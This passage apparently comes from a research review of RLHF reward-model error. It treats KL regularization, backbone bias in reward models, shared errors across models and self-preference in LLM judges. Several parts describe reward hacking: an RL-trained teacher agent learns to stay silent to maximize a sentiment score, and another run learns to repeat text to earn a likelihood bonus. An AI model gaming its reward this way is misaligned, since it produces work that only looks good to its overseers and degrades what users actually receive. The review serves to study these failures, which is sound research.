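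At 16 bits per parameter, 270,000 parameters amount to 4.3 million bits, or about 3 million nats. That is about 1/28,000 of the figure for a reward model with 7.5 billion parameters, but far more than any KL budget. Parameter counts give only an upper limit on complexity, so the true number of extra bits could be much smaller.

At the extreme, a reward inferred from demonstrations alone can be just a multiple of log π₀, so specifying it takes almost no extra bits. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a proof that any model trained to predict the next token implicitly contains a reward function. The proof assumes that the training text comes from nearly optimal experts. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning and recovers a reward for each token from the fine-tuned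 model.

The inference has two weak points. A trained network has one set of weights, and it may give no probability to some programs slightly longer than the one it approximates. A lower penalty would also apply to everything the reward model scores highly, including good responses, so it would cause harm only where the reward model is wrong.

### The silent teacher

To test whether a real imitator behaves like the ideal one, Cohen and colleagues set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. The language model Mixtral-8x7B, without any fine-tuning, wrote the student's lines. A second policy, the agent, wrote the teacher's. It started from Mixtral's predictions and was trained with reinforcement learning to adjust them. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the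 reply sounded. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

The usual per-token penalty did not work well. When the agent found a strategy that scored highly enough, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a policy that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation, and gradually raised that budget during training to either 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because its agent had earned much less reward than the others.

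The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5 points, and a silent exchange takes few tokens. If a friendly exchange took 40 tokens and a silent one 10, a conversation would fit six friendly exchanges, worth at most 6 points, or 25 silent ones, worth 12.5. The agents with 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges. Those with 10 nats had too few to make this switch and achieved silence less reliably.

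As in the proof, most of the agents' KL divergence from Mixtral came at the start. Once the transcript contained a few empty lines, Mixtral itself assigned a higher probability to more of them. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without increasing the KL budget, empty responses were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The KL divergence per token had fallen, but the agents' behaviour was at least as far from normal. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

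They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare the teachers in pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first policy named in each row, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

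More optimization made the teacher worse and simpler. The imitator and the reward model came from different developers and had different backbones, so a shared network cannot explain the result. The two models also confused different things. DistilBERT was not clearly wrong to call an empty reply neutral. The reward error came from using the sum of sentiment scores as a measure of good teaching, and Mixtral contributed by making silence carry little penalty.

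The evidence that Mixtral overweights silence is indirect. If a policy always shows some behaviour and its KL divergence from the imitator is at most 10 nats, the imitator must show that behaviour in at least one in e^10, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one in 22,000 of the conversations people would produce. If they are right, the average of δ over the agent's conversations is positive, but they did not check this against any training data. The argument is also weaker for an agent that is silent only some of the time. An agent that is silent in half of its conversations could stay within 10 nats even if Mixtral were silent in only about one in two billion.

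Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not test the whole theory. Silence is probably the best strategy for this reward, but that is not why it is simple, so the claim that reward-maximizing policies are simple remains untested. They also describe Solomonoff induction as an unrealistic algorithm, and the systems of 2024 as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. Mixtral also played the student, and its tendency to continue a pattern may have helped keep both sides of the conversation silent.

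### Later evidence and objections

More recent work supports the idea that a few early choices can redirect an imitator. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The two versions gave nearly the same predictions for more than 98% of tokens with one training method, and for more than 83% with another that had no KL penalty. On average, the differences were largest near the start of a response.

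The team then let the original model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two disagreed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution, or 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to the trained model's 25%. Replacing about 29 of the trained model's tokens with the original model's removed the gain. The reward was for correct answers, so the change was an improvement, but a flawed reward could presumably redirect a model by changing just as few tokens.

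The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* is more optimistic. It argues that modern training methods limit how much a policy changes at each update, which should make extreme and unexpected solutions less likely than in the game-playing systems of the 2010s. But limiting each update does not limit the total change over thousands of updates. The post also concedes that the change in outcomes matters, not the change in action probabilities. One reply suggests that a KL penalty keeps sentences natural but barely constrains long-term plans, so a model could write elegant reasoning that leads to blatant reward hacking. The silent teacher is a similar case, but without the written reasoning.

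Even without a KL penalty, the imitator may influence which flaw in the reward the optimizer finds. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, 2026) finds that when many policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends towards those with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* presents a public training run with the penalty set to zero, in which the divergence rose at first and then fluctuated while the reward kept increasing.

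Commenters on a LessWrong post about the paper, also called *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, disagree about whether imitation is the weak point. One suggests that a system that can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably also extrapolate from past behaviour to what would be normal there. Another replies that reward generalizes further, because people could confidently reward a program for winning at chess or curing malaria even if they would never have taken the same steps themselves.

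If the second commenter is right, the two errors may coincide less often than Cohen and colleagues fear, because in some new situations the imitator would be badly wrong while the reward model remained accurate. But in the commenter's examples, people can recognize when the goal has been achieved. The sentiment classifier could recognize a positive reply but not good teaching, and its scores led the agent to stay silent.

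## How much of its base model's bias does a reward model keep?

The silent teacher emerged from an imitator and a reward model with unrelated backbones. When the two share a backbone, fine-tuning the reward model on comparisons could in principle erase the backbone's existing biases. Measurements suggest that about 10,000 comparisons largely override some of these biases, but others remain after 100,000.

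### "Love" and "Freedom"

The most direct evidence comes from Christian and colleagues, who studied ten leading reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. In earlier work, Christian's team had used such models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

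To test whether this was part of a wider pattern, they used a dictionary compiled and validated by psychologists. It lists agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("family", "friendship"). The researchers scored these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. As answers to "the best thing", Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For "the worst thing", the pattern reversed. A backbone that favoured certain words whatever the question would not produce this reversal. The effect was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

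A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher for positive prompts, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference in care words clearly reversed for negative prompts, so some of these differences may come from models favoring particular words regardless of the prompt.

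Since optimization favours the highest-scoring responses, Christian and colleagues also looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens in the whole vocabulary. For Gemma-based models, an average of five were communion words and none were agency words. Llama-based models had more agency words in the top ten, with an average of 2.3, but still fewer than communion words, which averaged 3.7.

The same split appeared in the language models themselves. The researchers calculated the log-probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to each of 82 nouns from the dictionary as an answer. For positive prompts, Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and the pattern reversed for negative prompts. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so the bias predates any training on demonstrations or comparisons.

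They also worked out which reward would turn Gemma into Llama. It is log π_Llama(y)/π_Gemma(y), up to a scale and a constant, as with the implied reward in direct preference optimization. They weighted this log ratio by the average of the two probabilities to ignore tokens that neither model would ever produce. "Freedom" then scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size. Part of that growth could come from the weighting, which gives larger scores to models that put most of their probability on a single answer.

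### What the split implies about δ and e

No study of inherited bias seems to have measured the imitation error δ and the reward error e on the same responses. Christian and colleagues come closest, because they have both the learned rewards and the log-probabilities for the same words. But they don't have τ (how often people would give each answer) or r* (what each answer is worth).

Comparing two families partly gets around this. If we hold both to the same τ and r*, these cancel when we subtract one family from the other:

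log π_G(y) − log π_L(y) = δ_G(y) − δ_L(y)

r̂_G(y) − r̂_L(y) = e_G(y) − e_L(y)

Here G stands for Gemma and L for Llama. Any difference between the two imitators is a difference between their errors, and the same is true of the two reward models. Over any set of answers, the covariance of the two differences is

[Cov(δ_G, e_G) + Cov(δ_L, e_L)] − [Cov(δ_G, e_L) + Cov(δ_L, e_G)].

This algebra is not in the paper. If the two differences tend to have the same sign, as they did for agency and communion words, then imitation error and reward error are more positively related within a family than across families. We would expect a shared backbone to add this excess, but the errors within either family need not be positively correlated.

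For example, suppose the Gemma imitator answers "love" four times as often as "freedom", and the Llama imitator does the opposite. Suppose also that each family's reward model scores its imitator's more frequent answer one point higher. The table shows how far each model errs towards "love" over "freedom" under three assumptions about people.

| How people use and value the words | Gemma: δ | Gemma: e | Llama: δ | Llama: e |
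|---|---|---|---|---|
| They use and value both equally | +1.4 | +1 | −1.4 | −1 |
| They use and value them as the Gemma models do | 0 | 0 | −2.8 | −2 |
| They use them like the Gemma imitator but value them like the Llama reward model | 0 | +2 | −2.8 | 0 |

Under the first two assumptions, at least one family has both errors in the same direction. Under the third, neither family has both errors. The third assumption seems unlikely, since people tend to praise what they value, but only data on people could rule it out.

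The pairing also affects the optimized policy. At β = 1, optimizing the Gemma imitator against the Gemma reward model raises the odds of "love" over "freedom" from 4 to about 11, while optimizing it against the Llama reward model lowers them to about 1.5. A KL penalty would not correct the first result. Christian and colleagues likewise write that regularization "addresses only half the problem".

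One-word answers are an unusual test, and most of the results are rankings of groups of words rather than the errors of individual responses. In earlier work, though, the team found the same broad patterns when it searched for high-scoring answers several tokens long.

### How much training removes

The ten public reward models differed in more than their backbones, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used identical data and settings for both. The Skywork dataset had about 77,000 comparisons, and the subsets they took from Unified Feedback had 13,000 to 106,000.

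With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few checkpoints, and stopped changing about a third of the way through training. The two models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy". Training longer on the same comparisons did not close the gap, but using more comparisons narrowed it. About 100,000 seemed necessary to remove most of it.

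For scale, InstructGPT's rankings would yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so they contain less information than the same number of separate comparisons.

The figure of 100,000 isn't a general threshold. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than Gemma-based ones did. Their gap from the Llama-based models did not narrow during training on Skywork, may have widened, and remained with the largest dataset.

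The training method may also affect how much bias remains. Christian and colleagues examined two reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and found a striking gap between them. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it might preserve the base model's biases too. Christian and colleagues trained their own models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small set of additional ones. They did not test whether updating all the weights would remove more of the bias.

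### When the comparisons win

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They made two copies of a response, put a short statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of each, and recorded which copy a reward model preferred. If the statement doesn't change the response's worth, r* is the same for both copies, and any consistent preference is reward error.

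One reward model, built on Llama 2 7B, was trained on comparisons of Reddit comments giving legal advice. It scored a response higher with "I am a woman." added to the start 98.8% of the time. Adding the statement to the start of only the worse response in each pair lowered the model's accuracy from 79% to 61%.

Before any reward training, each base model had its own pattern of preferences when asked directly which copy was better. Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "I am white." to "I am hispanic.", while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on Reddit comparisons, the patterns converged. The reward models consistently preferred "I am a woman." to the other gender options, and usually preferred "I am black." to the other racial ones. When the same base models were trained instead on Anthropic's comparisons of machine-written responses, they tended to prefer no statement about gender.

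The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they asked different questions. Kumar and colleagues mainly asked which statement a model prefers, whereas Christian and colleagues asked how much two model families differ. The Gemma- and Llama-based reward models in Christian and colleagues' study also share a preference, since both had more communion than agency words in their top ten. The models in Kumar and colleagues' study still differed somewhat in how strong their preferences were. After training on legal advice, the average strength of their gender preferences ranged from 0.36 for Falcon-7B to 0.48 for Flan-T5-Large, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 0.5 (always the same preference).

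The comparisons may also contain much more evidence about some traits than others. As a simplification, suppose that after n comparisons that bear on a trait, the gap between two backbones shrinks to k/(n + k) of its original size. If k is 1,000, then 10,000 relevant comparisons leave 9% of the gap, while 100 leave 91%. Reddit comments are often personal, so a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons might contain plenty of evidence about responses that sound as if a person wrote them. A much larger dataset might contain almost no evidence about whether love is better than freedom, so the reward model would rely on its backbone.

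This explanation is a hypothesis, since neither team counted the relevant comparisons. The formula also doesn't fit Qwen, because it implies that a gap must shrink, rather than stay the same or widen, as relevant evidence accumulates.

A reward model that loses its backbone's bias does not necessarily become more accurate. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the reward model learned a strong error from the comparisons. Changing the backbone would do little to reduce that error. It is not known whether the error coincides with δ, because the researchers measured the base models' judgments, not how likely those models were to write each response.

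### Shared data or a shared backbone?

A clean test would vary the data and the backbone separately. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) provides a partial test. The paper is mainly about predicting the result of reinforcement learning on a new reward from policies already trained on other rewards, but it also tests how well other reward models can reproduce the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model.

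A weighted sum of several models' scores was fitted to the 8B model's scores. R² is the share of the variation in the 8B model's scores, across responses to the same prompt, that the sum explained.

| Reward models used to predict the 8B model | R², weighted sum | R², best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Five smaller Skywork models, trained on the same comparisons | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Nine models from other groups | 0.55 | 0.43 |

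Three of the five Skywork models had Qwen3 backbones and two had Llama 3.2. Training on the same comparisons therefore seems to produce similar scores even when the backbones differ. The backbone may still contribute to the similarity, since the two Llama 3.2 models came from the same broad family as the 8B model.

The two sets also differ in quality. On RewardBench 2, the Skywork models scored between 61 and 76, while the four outside models with published results scored between 26 and 58. Good reward models agree partly because they are right about the same things. If two models' errors are independent of each other and of true reward, the R² between the models is the product of their squared correlations with true reward. Two models that each correlate with true reward at 0.96 would have an R² of 0.85. Replacing one with a weaker model that correlates at 0.69 would lower the R² to 0.44.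 Quality differences alone could produce figures close to those for the best single models, although a correlation of 0.96 seems implausibly high for current reward models.

Hamidieh and colleagues also trained ten policies from the same imitator, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each against a different public reward model. Rewards from nine of the reward models typically explained 50% of the variation in the tenth's rewards, while the changes in nine of the policies' log-probabilities explained 88% of the variation in the tenth's changes.

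Under the closed form, the two percentages would be equal, because log π̂/π₀ is r̂/β plus a constant. In real training, the changes to the model were evidently more similar than the rewards that produced them. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that only a few changes to the starting model may be easy to amplify, or that different rewards may encourage some of the same useful behaviour. If the first explanation is right, the imitator influences which of a reward model's errors affect the final policy. The experiment cannot show whether those errors coincide with δ, because it has no human distribution to compare with.

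### Five pretraining runs, five fine-tuning runs

An older experiment changed the base model while keeping the comparisons fixed. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, the runs differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model for each task, giving 25 reward models per size and task.

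The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they diverged on the responses that optimization selects. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter reward model selected the best of 64 summaries. It scored that summary 2.21 points above an average one. Other reward models from the same pretraining run scored it 1.96 points above average, and those from different pretraining runs scored it 1.68 points above.

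The reward model thus overestimated its own choice, and other models from the same run repeated much of the overestimate. Two models from the same run also chose the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for models from different runs. The backbone therefore contributes to reward error even when the architecture, the source of the pretraining text and the comparisons are the same. Two backbones from different companies would probably differ more.

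Some errors appeared whatever the pretraining run. For a task in which the policy acted as a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the comparisons were in the form of a list. After RLHF, lists made up roughly half of the policy's answers for three of the five reward models tested, and also when Eisenstein and colleagues averaged all five. (The use of such averages as a remedy comes up in a later section.)

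A small error could have caused this. If the imitator gave lists 8% of the time, then under the closed form, raising the share to 50% takes a reward advantage of β·log 11.5. With this run's β of 0.05, that is only 0.12 points. By comparison, the best of 32 answers scored about 1.6 points above the average. If the imitator had already doubled the share of lists to 16%, the same advantage would have raised it to 69%.

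The policy in that experiment was a small PaLM 2 model and the reward models were versions of T5, so the failure did not require a shared backbone. The comparison data was a more likely link, because the researchers split one dataset in half and trained the reward models on one half and the imitator on the preferred responses in the other. But they did not report imitation error, so δ's contribution is unknown.

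An evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the reward model can also miss reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons, and with a PaLM 2 model that was not trained on them. The PaLM 2 model detected more reward hacking.

### Wrong answers that language models share

Research on question answering has a much larger sample, but no imitator or reward model in the usual sense. Besides the leaderboard described earlier, Kim and colleagues analysed 71 models on a second one, where each question had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Coming from the same company was associated with only 2 percentage points more agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy was associated with about 5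 points more.

Their experiment with language models as judges is the nearest analogue to measuring δ and e together, because it records a model's mistakes and the judge's mistakes on the same questions. Because the judge accepts any answer that matches its own, it overstates a model's accuracy by

P(both choose the same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong).

Suppose the model is right 60% of the time and the judge 80%, and both are wrong on 16% of questions. If each chooses at random among three wrong options on those questions, the judge overstates the model's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, the judge overstates it by 5.6 points. However, a wrong answer is not the same as an imitation error, and Kim and colleagues did not compare the models' answers with human ones.

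An apparent shared error can also be a fault in the test. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and found that every pair shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer, which the answer key marked wrong. For six of those questions, the key was wrong or there was more than one correct answer. The most consistent disagreements with a measure of r* are therefore worth checking before counting them as errors.

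*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tests whether models that write alike also fail alike. Tieman and Markou collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately, which indicates how many patterns the texts share. They then corrected for similarities that remained after shuffling each text, such as letter frequencies.

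Models whose writing was less alike on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers was −0.22, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The chance-corrected rate of shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Similarity of meaning showed almost no such trend.

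This suggests that the distribution a model learned to imitate is connected to the mistakes it makes in other tasks, which is roughly what a link between δ and e would require. The connection is weak, however, since a rank correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation. The result also depends on the correction for shuffled text. Without it, Tieman and Markou found that greater distance went with slightly more shared failure.

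### Can a bias pass through generated text?

Developers often train an imitator partly on text that another model wrote. This could give the imitator some of that model's biases, even when the text seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues described this phenomenon, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In a typical experiment, a teacher model that favors cats generates sequences of numbers, and a student model trained only on those numbers comes to favor cats more than it did before.

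*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) shows that a teacher can pass preferences to a student that started from different initial weights. Early experiments had suggested that the two must share initial weights, which would have made the effect matter mainly for models with a common backbone. The paper tests this with families of small models that differ in one respect at a time. Preferences still passed from teacher to student when the two had different initial weights, saw their pretraining data in a different order, or both. They also passed in both directions between models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, which cannot share initial weights because their layers differ in number and size.

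The effect may still be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) finds that it is strongest when LoRA adds a moderate number of weights and disappears when training updates all the weights. In some cases, the student showed the teacher's preference only when the system prompt from training was present.

If biases pass between families in practice, giving the reward model a different backbone from the imitator would not be enough to decorrelate their errors. The Rufus-Air imitator, for example, could have picked up its reward model's biases from the Qwen3 text in its training data. But the experiments on subliminal learning measured language models' preferences and did not test whether a reward model from the teacher's family would overrate what the student had learned.

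## Do learned judges overrate text that the imitator finds likely?

A reward model could favour the imitator's habits without sharing any particular bias with it, if it gave higher scores to text to which a language model assigns high probability. Unlike gaps in the data, this tendency would explain why the two models' errors might have the same sign.

### How a reward for likelihood sharpens the imitator

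Suppose the reward error grows with the imitator's log-probability, so that r̂(y) = r*(y) + c·log π₀(y) for some positive c. The closed form becomes

π̂(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + c/β)·exp(r*(y)/β).

Optimization now raises the imitator's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones. Suppose a user wants a name for a boat and five names are equally good. People would give each name 20% of the time, but the imitator gives "Aurora" twice as often as any other.

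| c/β | Odds of "Aurora" against any other name | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 to 1 | 41% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 8 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 32 to 1 | 89% |

At c/β = 1, the twofold excess becomes fourfold. Halving β doubles c/β, so harder optimization strengthens the effect even with the same reward model.

Some of the distortion would occur even with a perfect imitator. Since log π₀ equals log τ + δ, the combined error δ + e/β becomes (1 + c/β)·δ + (c/β)·log τ, and the last term remains when δ is zero. If people chose one of two equally good names 60% of the time, and the imitator copied them exactly, the optimized policy at c/β = 1 would choose that name 69% of the time.

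The last term can also work against the first. In the earlier example, the imitator answers in verse a thousand times too often, but still only 0.1% of the time. If there were only one possible verse answer and one ordinary answer, a likelihood bonus with c/β = 1 would reduce verse to one answer in a million, which happens to be the human rate. But if the ordinary answers were spread evenly over a million different wordings, the single verse answer would be a thousand times likelier than any of them, and the same bonus would raise it to half of the output. A likelihood bonus therefore gives the largest boost to responses with a fixed wording, such as a standard refusal or the silent teacher's empty line.

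### Do people prefer familiar text?

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the sharpening formula to explain mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving the same few responses. In one example, when asked five times for a joke about cars, a model told the same one about a flat tyre each time. They suggest that the people who compare responses have a typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have come across before, and to think a statement is more likely to be true when it is easy to read.

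To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers calculated each response's likelihood under two pretrained models and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to predict which response was rated more helpful. The weight on log-likelihood was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 (standard error 0.07 for both). When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the weights were 0.46 and 0.49.

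These weights cannot directly replace c in the formula, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the estimates use the average per token. A weight of 0.57 means that if one response's tokens are on average 2.7 times as likely as the other's, the first response has a 64% chance of being preferred. For responses of 200 tokens, the equivalent c is 0.57/200, or about 0.003. With β = 0.05, a twofold excess would then grow only to 2.08-fold.

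Even so, the effect on whole responses could be noticeable, because small differences per token add up. Suppose the average log-likelihood per token is normally distributed across the imitator's responses, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the same weight and the same β, optimization would raise the mean by 0.11, slightly more than one standard deviation. The policy would write more predictably overall, though no single response would gain much over a close alternative.

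A preference for familiar text is a reward error only if familiarity doesn't make the response better. Predictable wording may make medical instructions easier to follow, but it makes a joke worse. HelpSteer's correctness ratings can't be used to distinguish these cases, since two equally correct responses may differ in clarity. When the preference is an error, it falls in s − r*, the part of the reward error that more comparisons from the same people would not remove. If a developer defined r* as whatever labellers prefer, the preference would not count as an error, and the sharpened policy would be the intended result.

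The estimates also don't show that raters favour what an imitator overweights. If raters liked ordinary human phrasing, the weight would be positive even for a language model that copied people perfectly, because log π₀ includes log τ. In a broader check on four preference datasets and five pretrained models, Zhang and colleagues found that the preferred response was more likely under the model in about 54% to 62% of pairs. They did not adjust for correctness, so some preferred responses may have been more likely because they were better.

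Mode collapse is weak evidence for typicality bias. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other possible causes, including overfitting during supervised fine-tuning. Mode collapse is also not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce more varied output than the data they are meant to match.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) deliberately rewarded likelihood while training a model to follow instructions that a program could check. Each successful response earned a bonus based on its average likelihood per token under a reference model. Average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but a score for response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The trained model had learned to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the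 share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.71 to 0.18.

The formula c·log π₀ would not predict this result, because a bonus for the likelihood of the whole response would have discouraged the long, repetitive answers. Multiplying the average length by the average log-likelihood gives a total log-likelihood of roughly −730 before training and −1,140 after it. So whether a reward model responds to total or average likelihood affects which flaw the optimizer exploits.

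### Judges and perplexity

Most research on this question concerns language models used as judges. Researchers prompt the model to choose the better of two responses, usually without training it specially for the task. They often use perplexity, exp(−average log-probability per token), to describe how familiar a text is to the judge. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. In the experiment with the likelihood bonus, perplexity fell from about 4.5 to 2.0.

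*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared LLM judges with people on Chatbot Arena, a dataset of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between two models' responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Three of the eight judges instead tended to underrate their own responses.

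The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they looked for an explanation in six open models. As a response's perplexity fell, its chance of winning rose more steeply with four of these models as judges than with human judges. At a given difference in perplexity, these four models' preferences depended little on whether they had written the response themselves. In later tests, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models were also more sensitive to perplexity than people were.

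If human choices stand in for true reward, this is evidence for a positive c, though it uses the judge's likelihoods rather than the imitator's. The effect would add to any typicality bias in the human choices, because it is measured relative to those choices. But perplexity may not be the cause. For example, judges are also known to favour long responses, and if those have lower perplexity, a preference for length would look like a preference for familiar text.

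### Self-preference after correcting for quality

A model that gives its own answers high scores may have written good answers. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by taking the win rate a model gives its own answers and subtracting the win rate that a panel of three other language models gives them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its own answers better than those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while Llama judged Qwen's answers better 50.0% of the time. The panel judged Qwen's answers better 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated itself even though it rated its answers higher than Llama did.

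By this measure, larger models were less biased. The smallest Qwen2.5 model overstated its win rate by 41.7 percentage points, and the 14-billion-parameter version by only 2.1. But poor judgment can also raise this measure. Each Qwen model competed against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which presumably beat the smallest one nearly every time. If the smallest model's true win rate was 8%, a judge that chose at random would overstate it by 42 points without any preference for its own text.

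Style seems to explain part of the bias. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both sides' responses in the same style, the overstatement for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The panel may also share the judges' preference for familiar text, in which case subtracting its verdict would hide that preference. The researchers compared the panel's verdicts with people's on 100 pairs of responses, and the two agreed on 74%.

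Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check. Twelve judges decided whether each response met each criterion. For criteria that responses had failed, the researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own responses by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, although it was also the most accurate judge.

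Better programmers make subtler mistakes, which could explain some of this. But the ratio was still between 5 and 12 when the researchers compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time and counted only tests that both failed. Evidently, a large, capable judge can strongly prefer its own output, although the trend in Chen and colleagues' results might suggest otherwise.

Pombal and colleagues also tested whether perplexity explained the bias. For nine open models, they sorted responses into quarters by perplexity and recalculated the ratio within each quarter. Only the quarter with the lowest perplexity gave reliable results, because few of a judge's own responses fell into the others.

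| Benchmark | Ratio in the lowest-perplexity quarter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

Self-preference therefore persisted clearly on one benchmark, barely on another and not at all on the third. The matching was also rough, since a judge's own responses may have had lower perplexity than other models' responses even within the same quarter. The analysis excluded GPT-5 because its perplexities were unavailable.

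A more likely explanation for the programming result is that the judge repeats the mistake it made when it wrote the program. Different judges also shared some errors. On tests that every model's program had failed, the judges agreed in their pass-or-fail verdicts more often than chance would predict.

### When the text has no style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested judges on text they had not written. They gave ten models the same pool of 200 one-sentence story ideas, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model chose 20 ideas for a story, and repeated the task 30 times. The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one.

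Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But some models made selections that nearly every judge scored highly, and some judges gave higher scores overall. After adjusting for both, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It came from two judges that gave almost every selection similar scores, and without them the estimate was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

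Selections scored about 0.4 points higher when the prompt described them as the judge's "own" than when it attributed them to another language model, and their true source made almost no difference. This fits the rubric study, where the open models' self-preference ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for responses they recognized as their own and 0.72 for responses they did not recognize.

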